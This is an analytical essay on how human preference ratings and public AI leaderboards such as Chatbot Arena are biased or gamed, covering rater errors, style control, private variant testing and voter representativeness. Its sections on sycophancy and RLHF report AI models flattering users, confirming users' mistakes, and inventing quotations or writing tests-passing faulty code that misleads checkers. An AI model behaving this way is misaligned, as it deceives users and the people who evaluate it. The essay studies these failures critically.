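| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When models received no instruction about tone, raters reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. For assertive answers, raters reported less than a tenth as many. Raters reported errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers.

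The researchers' check was small, with about 60 answers per instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% represent roughly 6 and 14 answers with errors. They admit they weren't strictly unbiased judges of their own experiment. They also used the most common verdict among several raters, so an error that only one person noticed usually didn't count. These limits may explain part of the gap, but probably not a tenfold difference on assertive answers.

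Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality grade, but this may be because better answers sound more confident. The hidden instructions are better evidence of whether tone affects the grade, since they changed the tone on purpose. Answers written to sound assertive got slightly higher grades than normal ones, and answers written to sound cautious got the lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which must account for some of the low grades.

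Asking raters about each quality separately only partly solves the problem. When researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, raters correctly called it irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, perhaps because one bad impression affected their other judgments. Raters who checked a text for errors just before grading its quality gave grades that matched those errors more closely than other raters' grades did.

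The models in this study are now very old, and fewer people can check stronger models' answers. The clinicians' votes in *Preferred, Not Safer* suggest that expertise helps, but those clinicians had also graded each answer for harmlessness and accuracy, which visitors to a voting site don't do.

### Agreement with the user

A model can also please people by agreeing with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by confirming a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in all five assistants they tested. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

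To see whether human ratings encouraged this, the team, mostly from Anthropic, analyzed which replies Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen as more helpful. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

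No feature of an answer changed its chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though workers also rewarded truthfulness. A six-percentage-point gain would give a model 56% of votes against an otherwise equal rival and a 42-point lead on the Arena scale, more than the gap between first and tenth place in Arena's text ranking in late November 2026. A model would gain that much only if its answers always had the feature and its rival's never did.

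A second experiment tested whether raters prefer a correct reply to one that agrees with the user. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a reply that convincingly endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. When they chose wrongly, it was because they had no internet access and couldn't tell which reply was right, not because the false reply flattered their own beliefs, since they didn't hold the misconception themselves. The false replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

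The reward model behind Claude 2 did worse, preferring the false reply 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model still preferred the false reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. A correction evidently needs an explanation to be preferred over a false reply.

#### A re-test in 2026

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated user claims that deserved agreement from those that didn't. They worked at Meta, whose models compete on Arena. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's judgments of whether the agreement was inappropriate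 matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

They applied this to Anthropic's crowdworker data, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| The user's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
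|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the first two datasets, much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because people also liked agreement when they were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That seems fair for the crowdworkers, whose preference for agreement was much smaller on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. It is harder to accept for Arena, where the preference was strongest when someone defended bad conduct, and rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones.

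The overall figures also understate how much raters favored agreement, because many pairs of answers were equally agreeable. When the two answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time on Arena and among the crowdworkers, compared with 52% in Community Alignment. The figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain because they could be based on little more than 100 comparisons each.

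The contrast between Arena and the crowdworkers suggests a drawback of letting visitors judge answers to their own questions. Someone who asks whether it was fair to read a partner's messages has a personal interest in hearing yes, unlike a crowdworker who invents the same question. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including the models that wrote the answers, so this explanation needs a direct test.

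### Persuasion under a time limit

Ratings that overlook errors could do more damage once developers train models on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave a model a story, a question about it and two possible answers, and had it choose one and argue for it. People hired through Upwork then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could read the story, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a second task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

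The researchers compared each model before and after training with RLHF. For the stories, they tried one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. These resembled the tests the students tended to write.

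| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories | Model trained on judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. With the second reward model, people's verdicts on the stories were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The original model often argued for one answer and then supported the other, while the trained model stayed consistent and invented more believable quotations and statistics. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs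 but still made more mistakes.

#### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In their full account, on ICLR Blogposts, they report that the software cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by sounding convincing.

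Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the reward model based on general preferences, using the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with around 50% throughout the original experiment. When they shortened the stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen told them that human judges in earlier research had also worked without the full story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

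The replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human ratings. It leaves largely intact the original finding that people with three minutes to check a long story approved far more wrong answers when the arguments were polished, however the model learned to write them. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces a model that writes such arguments has lost most of its support. If anything, the corrected experiment is encouraging about preference data, since a reward model trained on general human preferences led the assistant towards correct answers once both had the facts.

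### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and then withdrew it because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI thought each change had looked useful separately, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

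Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

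The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if users in A/B tests liked the model.

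The episode is strong evidence that users can prefer a model its developer considers unsafe to release, because OpenAI withdrew the same model it had tested for user preference. It is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI made several changes at once, published no figures, and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

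### Surge AI's check of 500 Arena votes

Surge AI criticises open voting much more broadly, saying it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Chatbot Arena votes it analysed. In one example, a voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has an area of 117.

Surge AI sells ratings by paid experts and gains if developers stop trusting free ones. It doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties. It also claims, without giving a source, that voters spend two seconds on each decision.

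The 52% figure is hard to interpret without those details. If the reviewers could only choose a winner, random votes would differ from theirs 50% of the time, so Arena's votes would be useless for predicting which answer the reviewers prefer. But Arena's ranking plainly separates strong models from weak ones, which it couldn't do if voters chose at random. Perhaps the 500 votes were unusual, or many of the disagreements were about ties. When ties counted in the MT-Bench study, two people disagreed 37% of the time. Surge's examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but its percentage isn't a reliable estimate of how often they do.

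### How style control works

Surge also accuses voters of favouring long answers with bold text, lists and emojis. Arena's organisers accept that style affects votes, and their main reply is a statistical correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. It applies the same idea to human votes as AlpacaEval's length correction does to a model judge. The Bradley–Terry formula gets an extra term:

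P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz)))

Here *a* and *b* are the models' strengths, as before, *z* measures how much longer A's answer is in this comparison, and γ is the effect of length on votes, estimated from all the votes. The full version has three more similar terms, for lists, headings and bold text.

For length, *z* starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

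which the organisers then rescale so that they can compare the effects of different features. Dividing by the total means that relative length counts. An answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) is clearly longer than one of 20, and the formula gives 0.33. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens also differ by 20, but hardly anyone would notice, and the formula gives 0.02.

The calculation can separate length from strength because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer. Suppose that A and B meet many times, with these invented results:

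| A's answer compared with B's | A's share of votes |
|---|---|
| Same length | 52% |
| One unit longer | 58% |
| Two units longer | 64% |

Each extra unit of length adds about 0.25 to the log-odds that A wins, so γ is 0.25. When the answers are equally long, A wins 52% of the time, which is a 14-point lead on the Arena scale. If A's answers are usually one unit longer, the ordinary formula would put A about 57 points ahead. Style control would reduce the published lead to 14 points by attributing the other 43 to length.

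Those 43 points are realistic. In the 2024 data, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Formatting appeared to matter more when the calculation left length out, presumably because long answers tend to have more lists and headings.

Some models moved a long way in the ranking. The table shows overall ranks in August 2024, when models could still share a place.

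| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Two small, cheap models shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the correction but ranked well below it afterwards. A buyer who had chosen Grok-2 mini for its original rank would have been paying partly for longer, more heavily formatted answers.

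#### Emojis and tone

In 2025, Arena extended the correction to emoji count and emotional tone. A language model sorted the answers by tone into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. With this change, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the site dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

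The 64% figure isn't adjusted for which model wrote each answer, so part of the advantage may come from differences between the models. Tone is also hard to separate from content, because a harsh answer to a prompt like "Roast me" does what the user asked. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to insult them.

### What style control cannot correct

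Style control removes the average effect of features that software can count or classify, but a falsehood may persuade raters without any of them. If two answers have the same length, formatting and tone, but one invents a quotation to support its claim, every style term is zero and a vote for that answer counts in full.

Arena could add a term for assertiveness, since Hosking and colleagues showed that people can rate it. But that would penalise confidence in correct answers as well as wrong ones. To penalise only unwarranted confidence, the organisers would need to know which answers were correct, and if they knew that, they could include correctness in the score directly. A term for agreement would have the same problem, because a model should agree with users who are right.

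The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. A recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, and LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If half of the measured effect of length came from better content, a model whose answers were one unit longer would lose about 22 points it had earned.

LMSYS acknowledges this weakness, which comes from using votes on whatever answers the models wrote. It planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. A trial could show some visitors a plain version of an answer and others the same words with headings and bold text, which would isolate the effect of formatting quite well. The effect of length is harder to isolate, because it is difficult to make an answer much longer without adding information or padding, and voters may be right to treat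 those differently.

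## Whether developers and voters can distort a public ranking

Style control corrects for what answers look like on average, but it doesn't prevent developers or voters from manipulating the ranking. A developer can tune a model for the site's voters and release a different one, or test dozens of versions and publish only the best score. A voter can recognise a favourite model and vote for it regardless of what it writes.

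### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models with downloadable weights. A model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but it differed from the Maverick model that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's organisers described the ranked model as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

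The organisers published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. Press reports at the time put that version in about 32nd place. Arena's later correction for emojis and tone moved the experimental model down, so a cheerful style probably explains part of the difference in rank between the two versions.

The score belonged to a model that nobody could download. No statistical check on the votes would have caught this, because as far as anyone knows, the votes were genuine and the score fairly measured what voters liked.

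The organisers promised to change their rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it is retested. The rule would have covered Maverick, but it depends on the developer's honesty or on somebody noticing the difference.

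### How many models companies tested in private

Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* later the same month. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were by then judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores. Singh's team, many of them from Cohere, had become suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in unusually few comparisons. They combined records of 2 million comparisons and audited 243 models from 42 developers.

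The public records leave out unreleased models. To find them, Singh and colleagues wrote a program that collected about 150 comparisons a day from January to March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it. The site discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity, so the program should not have affected the ranking. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main ranking, and 16 more from Meta on the ranking for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories.

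These counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them. Several that called themselves ChatGPT were the Arena organisers' own routing systems, which pass each question to another model. The three months also included the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta's total may be unusually high. The abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, no longer names any company and refers to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before its public model took second place.

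LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. The organisers pointed out that their policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. They said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. They also said that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted six from Cohere, and say that Cohere submitted its private variants to measure the benefit of private testing and had never tested privately before.

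Both sides are partly right about the policy. It was public, but LMArena promised in the same reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. A small laboratory that read the old policy could have learned that private tests existed without realising that it could run 27 of them.

LMArena also defended private testing itself. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if the tests help developers suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

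### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits two copies of the same model, each with a true score of 1,400. Because the number of votes is limited, each copy's measured score is about equally likely to be too high or too low. The developer publishes the higher score. Both copies score too low only a quarter of the time, so the published score is too high three-quarters of the time.

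More copies make the bias larger. If the measured scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *N* identical variants will on average exceed the true score by

c(N) × σ

where σ is the standard error of one score and c(N) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For two variants c is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54, and for fifty it is 2.25. It grows slowly, because each new variant has to beat an already lucky leader.

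The table gives the expected excess when σ is 5 points. In the last column, the variants also differ in their real appeal to Arena's voters, with an illustrative standard deviation of 20 points.

| Variants tested | Best score above the true score, if the variants are identical | Best score above the average variant, if they really differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 6 points | 24 points |
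| 10 | 8 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 46 points |

LMArena used real votes to set up its own simulation of identical variants and found an excess of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, almost the same as in the middle column. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points for the same case, but two simplifications can explain most of the difference. The formula uses √(2 ln N) in place of c(N), which is too high when N is this small. With the exact value, their standard error of 6.34 points gives about 14. The formula also assumes that every vote has a winner. If 35% of votes are ties, each worth half a win, the standard error falls to about 5.1 and the excess to about 11.5.

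Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlapped, so the scores were no evidence of a difference. This is correct, because with margins that wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart in about a quarter of such tests. But the researchers' concern is that a developer who is allowed to choose between the scores will keep 1,069, even though the copies are identical.

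New votes gradually remove this kind of bias, as LMArena says, because the winning variant's luck doesn't carry over to them. How fast this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a model's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If the site adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, the score is about 6 points too high. After 27,000 new votes, it is 1 point too high. If the site dropped the private votes at release, the bias would disappear immediately, but the site couldn't publish a score until new votes came in.

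### Luck or real appeal to Arena's voters

Companies seldom test identical variants. A developer usually finishes training with several candidates that did well on different tests and must choose one. Singh and colleagues submitted two such candidates for Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Two equally appealing models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so these two probably differed in their appeal to voters.

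When variants actually differ in quality, the best score can be much further above the average, and new votes remove very little of the gap. A developer whose variants average 1,400 could test 27 of them and publish one at about 1,441, ahead of a rival whose only entry scores 1,420. Singh and colleagues found the same reversal when they simulated two model families.

The paper's summary of findings puts the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points, but its detailed account puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. These estimates can't come from the same assumptions. By the formula above, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants' scores, and the second implies about 27. The 100-point estimate is probably left over from an earlier simulation.

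LMArena criticized that earlier simulation in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It said the researchers had drawn numbers from a normal distribution with a spread they chose themselves, and that this choice determined the result. LMArena also objected that they had confused luck, which disappears with more votes, with real differences between models, which a benchmark should find because part of its job is to help select the best model.

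The objection to the arbitrary spread is fair, and it still applies to the smaller estimate, since nobody outside the companies knows how much their private variants differ. But the argument about real differences assumes that a model with more appeal to Arena's voters is a better model. Suppose the 20-point standard deviation in the table combines two independent parts, general quality (10 points) and a fit to the tastes of this site's voters (about 17 points). The winner's expected lead of 41 points over the average variant then divides like this:

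| Source of the lead | Points | Do new votes remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | 10 | No |
| Fit to Arena's voters | 29 | No |
| Luck | 2 | Yes |

Nearly all of a model's lead could be real, as LMArena holds, even if most of it is specific to the site, as Singh and colleagues hold. More votes on Arena could not separate the site-specific part from the rest. That would take outside evidence, such as ratings by a different group of people or tests with known answers. The fit to voters was evidently large for Maverick, because Meta had customised the model to suit them.

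### Who receives the votes and prompts

Each comparison also gives a developer information. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, while a developer whose model was hosted by another company could request only 20% of the data under the policy at the time.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download under various restrictions, had received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and that a figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's 40.9%.

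Some companies' models also appeared more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that the highest daily share for a single model was about 34% for both Google and OpenAI, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small company. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience. The 34% figures need some caution because, as the paper explains, each is the highest of many noisy daily estimates, which could be based on as few as 100 comparisons, and a company with many models has more chances of a high estimate.

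#### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data help by training three copies of a small Cohere model. The only difference was the share of training data that came from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
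|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the 112% relative gain that the paper reports. On the Arena scale, that increase equals about 205 points. The researchers call their estimate conservative because some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data to train on.

LMArena replied that this was not a gain on Chatbot Arena, since Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a model judge instead of human voters. LMArena is right, and the high correlation between the two rankings doesn't fully answer the objection, because two tests can rank existing models alike and still give different results for a model trained for one of them. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help with Arena's kind of prompt, but the 205 points don't predict how human voters would judge the model.

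Singh and colleagues treat the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to do well on Arena without improving in general. But training on real users' requests could make a chatbot more useful without raising its score on a multiple-choice exam. A better check would have tested the model on open-ended prompts from people who don't use Arena.

Old prompts are useful to developers partly because visitors often submit the same prompts again. Among 197,217 single-message conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of the prompts in an average month were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. This weakens the claim that the prompts on an open site are always new. Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025, and the filter now removes about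 10% of votes.

### Models that disappeared from the comparisons

Arena can't keep every old model in use. It officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models hardly appeared in comparisons during March and April 2025. The share was somewhat higher for open-weight models (87.8%) and fully open-source models (89%) than for proprietary ones (80%).

Removing a model can distort the scores if visitors' questions change afterwards, because the model's score is still based on the old ones. The questions did change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but was removed early, its score would barely reflect that.

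The researchers illustrated the problem with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model D lost to model B 90% of the time on one kind and beat it 80% of the time on the other. When visitors switched from the first kind to the second, the final order of all four models depended on whether D was still included. In another simulation, the researchers restricted which pairs of seven models could be compared, and the formula ranked four of the models in the wrong order.

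These simulations show that removing models could distort a ranking, but not that it distorted Arena's. Few real models change places as completely as D and B did, and the paper doesn't show that Arena's comparisons ever split into unconnected groups. The weights Arena introduced in July 2025 correct for how often each pair was compared, but they can't supply the missing votes on new kinds of question.

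### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. The table compares them with the later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Does Arena follow it? |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | No. Arena gives the score to the developer and removes the variant from the site. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints". |
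| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No. Arena may retire a model for reasons such as a newer version or cheaper, better rivals. |
| Choose pairs by how much a vote would reduce uncertainty | Not as a stated rule. Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments. |
| List every retired model | Yes, since June 2025. |

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Since September 2025, Arena has used a "preliminary" label that applies even if the developer tested only one variant. Arena won't stop a test of a public model once it has begun, so a developer can't withdraw a released model because its early results are poor.

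The label is useful, but it mainly addresses luck, which is the smallest part of the advantage when variants really differ. It also doesn't show how many variants a developer tried. Putting "Best of 27" next to a score would be much more informative, and Arena could do so without revealing the other 26 scores.

Private testing is still a large part of Arena's work. Its policy reserves at least 20% of comparisons for pairs of publicly available models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models.

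### Dishonest votes

Developers can gain an advantage from honest votes, but people can also vote dishonestly to raise a favourite model or lower a rival. Singh and colleagues did not study this themselves. They cite 2025 work by Min and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues (not the Huang who studied influential votes). Both teams found that people could work out which model had written an answer, despite the hidden names, and use this to shift the ranking at low cost.

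A small number of votes can change the order of the leading models because their scores are so close. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was ninth in Arena's text ranking, with 1,502 points and 22,920 votes. If its opponents were about equally strong, roughly 330 extra wins would have raised it by five points, level with fifth place. Gaining 100 points would have taken about 9,000 extra wins, so dishonest voters can reorder close rivals much more easily than they can make a weak model look strong.

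Unlike careless votes, dishonest ones all push in the same direction, so a larger total makes them less influential but never cancels them.

Arena filters out automated traffic and abnormal voting patterns. Under its 2025 policy, LMArena also delayed publishing new scores so that staff could check them for problems, and it was considering optional user accounts. Arena now uses a language model to look for prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, and this model flags fewer than 4% of votes.

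Requiring accounts would make it harder for one person to vote under many identities, but it would also put off some visitors, and the variety of visitors is the main argument for open voting. Singh and colleagues point to a weakness that Arena could fix more easily. At the time, the site told developers when a private test had begun and what anonymous name their model had, which could help a dishonest developer find it.

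None of this is evidence that anyone has rigged Arena's ranking on a large scale. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because Arena removes suspicious votes before publishing its data. Singh and colleagues gave this as a reason they couldn't investigate.

### Arena's customers

The site had only just become a company when Singh and colleagues wrote their paper. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI laboratories and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. The Next Web put the service's annualised revenue at $100 million by June 2026. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million and valued Arena at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

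Some of Arena's customers are companies whose models it ranks, so it has a reason to keep them happy, especially since they can cut their spending at any time. But it also has a strong reason not to sell places in the ranking, because customers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted. There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a model's score.

When Arena announced the October investment, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and said it was starting to take on this role. Arena also says in its policy that the code for calculating the ranking is public and that anyone can audit the ranking with the data it releases.

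An audit of this kind could show whether Arena had altered scores after people voted, but not whether paying customers had been able to run more private tests or which scores they had chosen not to publish. Arena could answer those questions by publishing a list of its customers and the number of private variants for each developer. Its commitment to share data has also become vaguer. In May 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July, but the later policy refers to "a fraction of the data collected from the platform".

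The paid service could affect the ranking even if Arena treats every vote fairly. A developer that buys a detailed account of what Arena's users like can train its next model to suit those preferences, while a small laboratory that can't afford the service has less information to work with. Some of the most useful information is now for sale, whereas the 2025 dispute was over unequal access to data that Arena gave away.

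Scale AI has a similar conflict. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) groups its rankings with Chatbot Arena as "private evaluators", organisations that keep some or all of their evaluation process hidden. In October 2026, Arena began to publish its Alignment Index, which covers misbehaviour by agents. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A low place there could harm a company more than losing a few points for style.

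## Whose preferences are counted, and whether one ranking can represent them

Even if nobody manipulates a ranking, it can misrepresent people. The voters may not resemble the people who will use the models, or the users may disagree so much that an average describes none of them. Better recruitment can correct only the first problem, because a representative sample would include the same disagreements.

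### What is known about Arena's voters

Arena publishes the language of the prompt with each vote, but not the voter's age, country or identity, so outsiders have to guess who voted from what they asked. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted votes on 23 models in the four most common languages between April and July 2025. English accounted for 71% of these votes, Polish for 13%, Russian for 10% and Chinese for 7%. There were nearly twice as many votes in Polish as in Chinese, although Chinese has more than twenty times as many speakers.

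The prompts also suggest that the voters are enthusiasts. A large share are about programming, and Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 that were just greetings such as "hi there". Another 205 were versions of a well-known test question, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Voters picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, although the answers were usually about equally good.

A pollster who reaches too few older people can give more weight to the ones who answered. Arena can't do this without knowing its voters' ages, and age affected HUMAINE's rankings more than any other trait did. The French site compar:IA has the same problem.

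### PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) produced the first large dataset that links ratings to detailed profiles of raters from many countries. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Two samples roughly matched the American and British censuses on age, gender and ethnicity, and the other participants came from 33 smaller national studies.

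Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message in about 50 words each, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. The task took 70 minutes on average. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

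The ranking changed with the raters' region. Compared with its overall rank, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, while Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this must be noise, because random samples of only 100 people also produced different rankings. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in free conversation, and Claude 2 did the reverse. When the researchers applied their method to Chatbot Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models ranked much higher than they had in PRISM. A good rank among people who ask about code may therefore mean little to someone who wants to discuss religion or abortion.

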